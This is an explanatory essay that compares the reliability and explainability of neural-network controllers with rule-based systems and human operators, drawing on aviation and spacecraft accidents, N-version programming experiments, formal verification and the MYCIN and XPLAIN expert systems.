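# Reliability and Explainability of Learned Controllers Compared with Rule-Based Systems and Human Operators

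## What are rule-based and learned controllers, and what counts as reliable or explainable?

A controller reads sensor data and chooses a machine's next action, such as how far to turn a wheel, open a valve or move a wing surface. The physical system it controls, such as an aircraft, a car or a tank of water, is called the plant. People write a rule-based controller's behaviour explicitly, as rules, formulas or ordinary code. A learned controller is usually a neural network, and an algorithm fits its behaviour to data, demonstrations or rewards. Whether only rule-based controllers are reliable and explainable, as many people assume, depends partly on evidence and partly on what "reliable" and "explainable" mean, since each word covers several properties.

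A controller and its plant form a loop, which Leveson describes in a Communications of the ACM column on software and safety. The controller compares the plant's state with the control goals and sends a signal to an actuator, such as the motor on a valve. The actuator changes the plant, sensors report the new state, and the cycle begins again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the controller's next input. A person can act as the controller, and often a person and a computer share the role.

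The loop also determines what a specification, the written statement of what a system must and must not do, should cover. Tran and Xiang (2020) observe in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that specifications for a neural network on its own usually concern its outputs, while those for a network that controls a plant usually concern the plant's states. A specification for a valve controller, for example, should require that the tank does not overflow, rather than restrict the numbers the controller produces.

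### From written rules to fitted networks

The mapping from what a controller observes to what it does is its policy. At its simplest a policy is a single rule: if the water is low, open the valve. A little richer is the PID formula (for proportional, integral and derivative), a workhorse of industrial control:

u = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of e over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

Here u is the action and e is the error, the difference between the target and the measured value. An engineer chooses the three constants. When one set of constants doesn't work across the whole operating range, as with an aircraft at low and high speed, engineers divide the range into regions and choose constants for each. This is called gain scheduling.

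Further along the spectrum, people specify a problem whose solution is the policy, instead of writing the policy themselves. In model predictive control, a computer uses a mathematical model to predict the plant's behavior some steps ahead, finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that respects the constraints, applies the first action and then solves the problem again. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) explains that, for linear plants with a standard quadratic cost, the solution depends only on the plant's current state. A computer can therefore calculate every solution beforehand and store them as a table that divides the space of states into flat-sided regions, each with a linear formula. The controller then finds the region containing the current state and applies its formula. The table resembles a rulebook,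 but its entries are computed rather than written by a person, and their number can grow exponentially with the prediction horizon and the number of constraints.

One way to train a learned controller is imitation learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network until its actions match recorded demonstrations. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, usually in a simulator, and the algorithm adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) describes a predictive and a reinforcement-learning version of adaptive cruise control. The predictive version calculates how the car and the one ahead will move over a finite horizon and chooses a command that keeps a safe gap. The reinforcement-learning version has no explicit model of the cars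 and learns its policy by repeated trial.

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes ordinary software as deductive and machine learning as inductive. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, whereas a learning algorithm infers rules from examples, so its specification is in the data and training process rather than the code. The two kinds of controller are made differently, but the finished controllers may not differ at all.

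### A water tank

Take a tank with an inlet valve and a steady outflow. Let e be the target level minus the actual level, so that e is positive when the water is too low. Let u be the valve opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). And let ReLU(x) = max(0, x), a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero; "ReLU" is short for rectified linear unit, and it is among the most popular building blocks of neural networks. Now set

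u = ReLU(e + 1) − ReLU(e)

This is a neural network, though a tiny one, with one input, two neurons and one output. Its behaviour falls into three cases.

- When e is below −1, both e + 1 and e are negative, both terms vanish, and u = 0.
- When e lies between −1 and 0, only the first term survives, and u = e + 1.
- When e is above 0, both terms survive, and u = (e + 1) − e = 1.

In words: keep the valve closed while the water stands more than one unit above the target, open it gradually as the level falls back towards the target, and open it fully below the target. The network does not approximate these three rules. It is the same function. An engineer could have written the rules on a card, or an algorithm could have fitted the two neurons to an operator's logs, and no test of the finished controller would tell the two apart. (Where the water settles is a fact about the loop and not about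 the formula. If the outflow is half of what the open valve supplies, the level comes to rest half a unit above the target, where u is one half.)

This equivalence holds in general. Every ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, one made of straight or flat pieces joined at their edges. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives the converse, that a ReLU network of depth at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1 can represent any continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs. With one input, as in the tank, two layers are enough. Arora and colleagues show in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) that a two-layer network needs at least p − 1 neurons to express p pieces, so the tank's two neurons are the fewest that can represent its three rules. The same theorem covers Karg and Lucia's tables. They prove that ReLU networks can reproduce such a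 table exactly, using a pair of networks for each control output and subtracting one from the other, as in the tank formula.

This also applies to trained networks, not just those built by hand. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained policies for simulated walking, running and swimming bodies and counted the regions the policies passed through, each with its own linear rule. They liken the result to gain scheduling.

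The match between rule-based controllers and neural networks has minor exceptions, but these do not make the two different in kind. A ReLU network can closely approximate a thermostat that switches abruptly between on and off, but cannot match it exactly. Networks built from smooth functions have no straight pieces. A PID controller's output depends on accumulated error, so a matching network would need that quantity as an input.

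A network's size matters more. By Karg and Lucia's formulas, each extra layer in a network with two inputs and ten neurons per layer adds 110 stored numbers but multiplies the number of regions the network is guaranteed to be able to represent by at least 25. Trained policies do not use all of that capacity. Cohan and colleagues found that the density of regions grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Even so, a network that steers from camera images may have millions of weights, too many for a person to read it as a set of rules.

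Learned and rule-based controllers usually differ in where their behaviour came from, how large they are, and whether anyone wrote a specification before the controller existed. All of these differences reflect common practice. A team can write a specification before training a controller, and programmers sometimes write code without one.

Learning from data makes a controller vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that environments change with time and that a model's own influence on actions may change them further. The second problem is always present in a closed loop, where the controller's actions affect its later inputs. A network that imitates a skilled operator has seen only the states a skilled operator lets the plant reach,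 and its first small mistake can take the plant into a state missing from the training data. Hand-written code can also fail when conditions change. Leveson recounts in Communications of the ACM that the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. Designers therefore state an operational design domain, the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system should work.

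### Reliable, safe, and good on average

NIST, the American standards institute, uses an international definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A reliability figure is a probability, and it is close to meaningless if it omits the time or the conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask for a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope, and documented evidence before anyone makes a reliability claim.

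For a controller that works continuously, like the tank's, the natural measure is a failure rate per hour. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance of running for t hours without failure is exp(−λt), so a rate of one in a million per hour gives about a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 hours. For a device that acts only when needed, such as an emergency valve that may sit idle for months and then have to open at once, engineers use the probability of failure on demand. Multiplying this probability by the number of demands per year gives the yearly rate of hazardous events (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025, *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*). A valve that fails once in 500 demands and faces five demands a year will let a hazard through about once a century if there is no other protection.

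The industrial standard IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the last. Level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, while level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For continuous operation, level 4 allows between one failure per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. The per-demand and per-hour figures have different units, so they can't be compared directly.

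These calculations were developed for parts that break. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, distinguishes a failure, after which a component no longer functions as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures, but the guidance does not count them as failures. Most software problems, whether the software is learned or written, start as errors. A network that misreads one kind of junction has had that flaw since it left the factory, rather than developing it through wear. One can still give it a failure rate, but the rate depends on how often the car meets such junctions, and therefore on where people drive it.

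Safety is a separate property from reliability. A perfectly reliable tank controller will flood the floor every time if someone sets the target level above the rim. A controller that shuts the valve at every flicker of the sensor will never cause a flood, but it will be useless for supplying water. Leveson stresses in a column that an accident can result from the way components interact even when every component works exactly as required.

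Reliability also differs from average performance. Suppose one tank controller always holds the level two centimetres off target, and another holds it perfectly except for one overflow a month. The second may well have the smaller average error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference for software agents built on AI models, using categories borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. One of their scores is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while an agent that passes every task half the time scores 0, although both have the same average success rate. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. They also note that a less capable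 system can be highly reliable within its operating range, which describes a good thermostat.

### What people want from an explanation

Suppose the water in the tank stands 0.4 units above the target, and someone asks why the valve is 60% open.

One kind of explanation is a trace, a list of the steps that led to the output. For example, the input was −0.4, the first neuron gave 0.6, the second gave 0, and the difference is 0.6. Any neural network can be traced this way because it works by arithmetic. A large network's trace is complete and accurate, but it runs to millions of multiplications, so it is useless to almost everyone.

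Another answer is a rationale, an account of why those steps are the right ones. For example, the valve might begin to close at the target rather than below it because there is a generous margin under the rim and running dry would be worse than running high. Neither the formula nor the three rules contain this reason. A rationale comes from the designers, if they had one and wrote it down.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the output, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Pan and colleagues contrast expert systems, whose inference rules people could inspect, with generative AI models, whose written reasoning can misrepresent how they reached a conclusion even when the conclusion is correct.

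A person may also want to predict what the controller will do. Lipton calls a model simulatable if someone can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses much the same test and limits the depth of decision trees in its experiments so that they can pass it. Small models pass more easily than large ones, whatever their type. Lipton concludes that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. According to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), people also cannot work through a very large number of simple rules in their heads. A weaker property, decomposability, requires only that each part have its own meaning. For example, the 1 in the tank formula is the height above target at which the valve shuts.

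Finally, an engineer may want to find and fix a fault. Suppose the valve should shut at half a unit above the target. Fixing the rules means editing the two lines that mention the band, while fixing the network means doubling the input weights, which gives u = ReLU(2e + 1) − ReLU(2e). The repair is easy because we know what each number does. In a large network, a single weight helps set the formula in many regions, so a change that fixes one region may cause errors in others. Large rule sets, in which one rule's conclusion triggers the next, can have the same problem.

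In practice, a system may have some of these properties but not others, and different people need different ones. A pilot mostly needs to predict what the autopilot will do. An accident investigator needs a faithful trace, and a rationale written before the flight is of little use.

### Standards and comparisons

"Standard" can also mean either a level to be met or a document, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles or DO-178C for aircraft software. "Bar" is a less ambiguous word for the level. The FAA guidance is a document that contains a bar for catastrophic failure conditions, which should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. According to the same guidance, meeting this number is not necessarily enough to show that a design complies with the rule.

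Whether a learned controller is good enough also depends on what it is compared with. The obvious comparison is with the rule-based controller it would replace, on the same plant and task. Another is with the person who would otherwise do the job. That comparison has to specify which person, because the average driver, with tired and drunk drivers included, sets a lower standard than a careful and alert one. A defined model of a human driver used as the standard for an automated one is called a reference driver.

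Both comparisons are relative. A learned controller could outperform both the rules and the driver and still fall short of the required standard, or it could meet that standard without anyone being able to show it. A third comparison is therefore with what people can prove or measure. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system before and during use, and a safety case organizes them to show that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This comparison also applies to human operators and rule-based controllers, since readable rules without evidence justify no more confidence than a network without evidence.

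## How reliable have rule-based systems been?

Airliner software is the strongest evidence that rule-based controllers can be reliable. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) reported that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, at least where airlines operate to North American and Western European standards. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported the same of accidents that write off the aircraft, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Rushby also credits a software-based terrain warning system with largely ending accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, which used to cause about half of all aviation deaths.

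Rushby counts one aircraft accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents to which software contributed. From these he estimates that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million flight hours, or more often. None of those failures destroyed an aircraft, but the estimated rate is a hundred times what regulators allow for catastrophic failures.

### Who deserves the credit?

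Rushby offers several explanations for the good record. Investigators study every accident, and their findings shape later rules. Passenger aircraft are much alike and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, slowly enough for standards committees to keep up. A small number of experienced companies write the software, and Boeing and Airbus work closely with them. These companies also follow guidelines, which at that time were DO-178B, the predecessor of today's DO-178C.

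Nobody outside the companies can separate these causes, because the companies do not publish their defect data. The guidelines also ask for evidence that code is correct, whereas regulators set a tolerable rate of failure, and it isn't obvious how more of the first delivers less of the second. Rushby connects them by calling software "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Then

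chance of failure ≤ (chance that the software is imperfect) × (chance that imperfect software fails)

Careful development reduces the chance that software is imperfect, and testing reduces the chance that imperfect software fails. Aircraft certification assumes that imperfect software will fail, so its guidelines alone would have to bring the chance of imperfection down to about one in a billion. Rushby doubts that they do. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft on a massive scale. If this testing brings the chance that imperfect software fails below one in 1,000, the chance of imperfection need only be about one in 10,000 to achieve a failure rate of one in 10 million. He admits that his calculation takes shortcuts. Still, the same safety record could come from superb development or from fairly good development followed by a great deal of testing.

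The little data that exists does not favor the guidelines. In a study Daniels cites, German used automated tools to look for anomalies in the code of a military transport aircraft and found no significant difference between software developed to the strictest level of DO-178B and to the next level down. Daniels worries that because nobody knows which activity is the one that matters, companies could drop it to save money.

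He also suspects that pilots deserve some of the credit for this record. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005 and upset the aircraft's flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

The reliability record also depends on what counts as a software error. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway, and one main wheel touched down about nine seconds before the other. The software blocked reverse thrust until both legs of the main landing gear carried weight. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Daniels mentions this overrun as a case of software correctly implementing unsafe requirements, so it does not contradict the claim that no such accident came from software failure, though a passenger would probably consider it one.

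### Code that did what it was told

The best-known case came after both reviews. Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) quotes an account saying that the engine housings produce their own lift when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. This lift tends to raise the nose in a way that US regulations forbid. Small changes to the wing were not enough to fix this, so Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

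It worked as follows when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

1. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.
2. If that sensor gave a high reading, MCAS moved the tail for up to about ten seconds, whatever the other sensor showed.
3. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. Five seconds after they released it, MCAS moved the tail again if the reading was still high.
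4. Nothing limited the number of repetitions, so one stuck sensor could eventually drive the tail to its full nose-down position.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut power to the tail motor, as Boeing had by then advised, but could not turn the backup hand wheel against the force of the air. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

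Bergstra and Burgess point out that the obvious repair, using both sensors, is ambiguous. If MCAS exists to prevent stalls, it should act when either sensor gives a high reading, because missing a real stall is the greater danger. If it exists only to make the controls feel as the regulations require, a false alarm is the greater danger, so it should act only when both sensors give a high reading. Boeing has said that MCAS was not an anti-stall system, but other analysts think it was. The right rule depends on the rationale for MCAS, so it can't be determined from the code alone.

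A rule-based system can fail even when it has extra sensors and a written check on their readings. On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight-control software was designed to handle spikes by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds when a reading jumped away from the others. But if another spike was present as the 1.2 seconds ended, the software accepted it as real. This happened twice, and the aircraft pitched sharply down each time. In total, more than 100 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. This is the accident in Rushby's count. Australian investigators knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, so even a long record of good service had not revealed the flaw.

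Spacecraft have failed in similar ways. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined five accidents from the late 1990s and concluded that in most cases the components worked as specified. Before the Ariane 5 rocket exploded, its main and backup guidance computers both received the same unexpected value and shut themselves down, as designed. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where a backup helps, but not for a design error that both computers shared.

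The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its leg sensors gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this signal, but it was missing from the software requirements. The software most likely registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at 22 meters per second.

Other cases in Leveson's study fit the pattern less well. A Milstar satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in a file. Before launch, another engineer noticed that the rocket's software was reporting no rotation, when it should have registered the Earth's. She left a voicemail and sent an email, but nobody followed up in time. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because ground software supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. By one account nobody had specified the units, while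 by another the specification required metric units and the programmers missed a conversion factor buried in an old equation.

### Are flawed requirements to blame?

Leveson writes that almost all software-related aerospace accidents involve flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. If she is right, much of the reliability problem lies outside the code, and replacing hand-written rules with a neural network would neither cause nor fix that part.

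Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, classified 87 software errors on the Voyager spacecraft and 122 on Galileo as safety-related. They arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Engineers found these errors in testing before the spacecraft flew, so they show which mistakes survive until late in development but do not establish what causes accidents.

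Johnson and Holloway raise a more basic objection in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*. After an accident, one can always write a requirement that would have prevented it, and they call it hindsight bias to conclude that the missing requirement was the cause. Published percentages also depend heavily on how people sort the errors. Vinter, using nine broad categories, attributed 24% of more than 1,000 bug reports to requirements. Beizer, whose earlier work Vinter built on, used several dozen categories and attributed 8% of more than 16,000 reports to requirements. Johnson and Holloway also quote a claim that requirements errors cause over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems, which its own author attributes to a study "that has become folklore".

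Their main example is a passenger jet that lost power in one engine minutes after takeoff in 2002. The engine's electronic controller had two channels. One had shut down after electrical charge in unused memory changed some stored bits. The other had also shut down, probably because solder joints had cracked. One analyst could blame the requirements, which didn't include resistance to changed bits, while another could blame the detailed design or the circuit boards, since both channels used the same vulnerable parts.

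A newer NASA study, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, has the same difficulty. It sorts 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Extra code could have prevented the problem in 40% of them, and only 16% were programming errors in the traditional sense. Prokop is reluctant to equate missing code with missing requirements. For example, F-22 fighters had software trouble when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Prokop asks whether the requirements should have covered the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem. Prokop also classes the Ariane 5 loss as a programming error, whereas an analyst quoted by Johnson and Holloway calls it a requirements error.

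A weaker version of the claim is therefore true. Ordinary coding errors cause a minority of the known aerospace failures, and many of the rest involve situations that nobody had planned for. How many of those count as requirements failures depends largely on how the term is defined.

Blaming the requirements can also end an investigation too early. In *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, Appicharla (2023) criticizes one analysis's conclusion that MCAS implemented its requirements correctly and that engineers should therefore write better ones. Appicharla objects that this leaves out the human and organizational decisions behind the requirements. Leveson's cases support this objection. For example, the office in charge of the Milstar launch had halved its support for monitoring software because the software seemed mature.

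### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

N-version programming is a precaution against unknown errors in a program. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results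 differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To see what independence would predict, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. The chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance that exactly one version fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all versions, so the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates this as about 127 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be explained by chance.

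The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. Suppose, for example, that 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but two versions fail together on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

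The result started a long dispute. Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual student programming rather than proper N-version programming. They said the problem was small and there were too few tests before acceptance. Their own study at UCLA had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

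In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA study never tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not such a test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They add that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Their strongest evidence is a NASA follow-up with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. The follow-up used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part.

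Knight and Leveson did not claim in their original paper that voting is useless, though the dispute might suggest they did. Their versions failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. This was a large improvement, but a group of three independent versions with the same average would have failed on only one or two. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates aviation requires.

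Programs written by AI coding agents have also failed together more often than expected. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same radar specification to a range of agents and kept the 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected. Combining programs in groups of three and taking the majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

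Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same across 224 programming problems and 12 AI models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

### What proof adds

Hand-written code has an advantage that none of these failures removes. People can sometimes prove that it meets its specification for every possible input.

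CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria proved, with a computer checking each step, that the translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with huge numbers of randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler they tested, but CompCert's were confined to parts the proof did not cover. The proof assumes that its formal descriptions of C and the processor are accurate, and it applies only to source programs whose behavior the C language defines. It also does not show that the source program is well designed, and a correct translation would preserve design flaws such as those in MCAS.

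The other project is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls other programs' access to the computer's memory and processor. In 2009 Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code follow their specification. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof work uncovered 144 more. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler.

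Such proofs show that code meets its specification, but many of the failures in the accident record arose because the specification did not match real conditions. Among the 55 incidents, Prokop found none that came from a compiler, programming language or operating system. Proof could have caught some of the coding errors, perhaps including the number overflow that destroyed Ariane 5. But engineers would have had to specify the range of values the rocket could produce, and a proof based on Ariane 4's range would have succeeded despite the error. Rushby therefore suggests using formal methods earlier, to check whether the requirements meet the safety goals.

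### The tasks people gave to rules

The good record of rule-based controllers also reflects where people used them. A flight-control program receives a few dozen measured quantities, and engineers understand the physics that connects them. They can say in advance what the aircraft should do, test the program against that description, and design it to hand control to a pilot when something unexpected happens. CompCert and seL4 had a similar advantage, since their developers could write down what a correct result is.

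People can easily recognize a pedestrian in a camera image, but nobody has managed to write rules for doing so that cover every posture, coat and kind of weather. Programmers tried for decades to specify by hand which edges, shapes and textures a computer should look for. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. A neural network failed 15% of the time, while the best rival, which relied on features designed by people, failed 26% of the time. Even that rival had learned from data how to combine those features.

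Rule-based object recognition has no long service record comparable to that of airliner software because it rarely worked well enough to be used. Comparing flight-control code with a network that processes camera images mostly compares a task that is easy to specify with one that is hard to specify. Even flight control can include conditions that are hard to define. The designers of the aircraft in the Warsaw accident had to define when an aircraft has landed, and their definition did not cover a landing on one wheel.

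## Were rule-based systems ever explainable?

Rule-based systems are considered explainable largely because of expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Most of these programs advised people rather than controlling a plant, so they were not controllers in the strict sense. But their builders worked hard to produce explanations from the written rules, and several builders reported frankly how well they had succeeded.

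### How MYCIN answered "why"

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics, and it did well in formal evaluations. Under a typical rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (the result of a staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules that could settle the goal, then tried to establish their conditions, which became new goals. It prompted the doctor for any facts it needed.

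*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program kept a tree recording each goal and the rules it tried. A doctor could type WHY to move up the tree to the goal that the current question served, or HOW to move down to the evidence for a conclusion the program had already reached.

In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection began outside the hospital, Rule 37 gives strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again and learns that Rule 3 uses the category to identify the organism. When the doctor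 asks HOW the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 27. When asked how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

This is a mostly faithful trace, because the program generated it from the rules it had run. All the rules were combinations of 60 basic elements, each with its own English template, so a new rule needed no separate description. But Scott and colleagues wrote their knowledge of the interpreter, the part of the program that decides which rule to try next, into the explanation code by hand, so anyone who changed the interpreter also had to remember to change the explanations.

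### What the rules left out

Since MYCIN could explain itself, its rules looked like ready-made teaching material. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes what happened when he built a program called GUIDON to teach them to medical students. One of the rules has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available, rather than laboratory findings about the organism.
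3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence for pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The conditions look alike but serve different purposes. The first three set the context, and their order makes MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis before it determines whether the meningitis is bacterial. The fourth prevents MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks, and only the fifth is medical evidence. Swapping the fourth and fifth would leave the rule logically unchanged, but MYCIN would then ask about drinking even when the patient is a small child.

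The rule does not include the medical reason for it. Alcoholics are prone to inhaling fluid from the mouth and throat, which carries bacteria into the lungs, and they are less able to fight infection. A student who asked WHY would get the rule and its number, but not this explanation.

MYCIN's traces also leave out the strategy. The program asks about alcohol before steroids because the alcohol rule is number 535 and the steroid rule is number 543, and the rules are numbered in the order people typed them in. Settling on meningitis before asking about bacteria, however, was a sensible plan for narrowing down the diagnosis. Both kinds of ordering look the same in a trace, so a student can't tell which one was planned.

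The missing reasons matter most in unusual cases. Another MYCIN rule prohibits prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. A doctor who knows this can see when to break the rule, because discolored teeth are better than dying of the infection. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give a similar case, in which MYCIN correctly recommends two drugs but its rule omits the reason, which is that they work better together than alone.

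The reasons for the rules could not always be written down. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. Reorganizing the rules later took many hours with the people who had written them. His original report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), adds that other people found the rules difficult to modify.

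### Storing the reasons

One response was to make the reasons part of the system. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) discusses an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly too large an amount. The program could describe its steps, such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if a patient's blood calcium was above 10, but it could not give the medical reason for this one. High calcium and digitalis both make stray parts of the heart more likely to start setting the pace, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Swartout compares the program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

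Swartout also sat with medical students and doctors in training while they used the program, and noted their questions. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program had no way of giving the reason, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

Storing a written explanation beside each piece of code is an easy fix, but the explanation is no longer faithful if a programmer changes the code without updating the text. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, avoided this by generating the code from the reasons for it. People supplied medical facts (such as what high calcium does to the heart) and methods (such as how to adjust for a patient's sensitivities). An automatic programmer combined them to write the advisory program and recorded how it had derived each part. When a doctor asked for a justification, XPLAIN looked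 up the current step in that record.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, reports rebuilding major portions of the digitalis program this way, with better explanations. Separating facts from methods also made the program easier to change, since most of the methods would work for other drugs. XPLAIN guarantees that the code follows from the stated reasons, but people have to write down the facts and methods and make sure they are right, because the system will repeat a false one.

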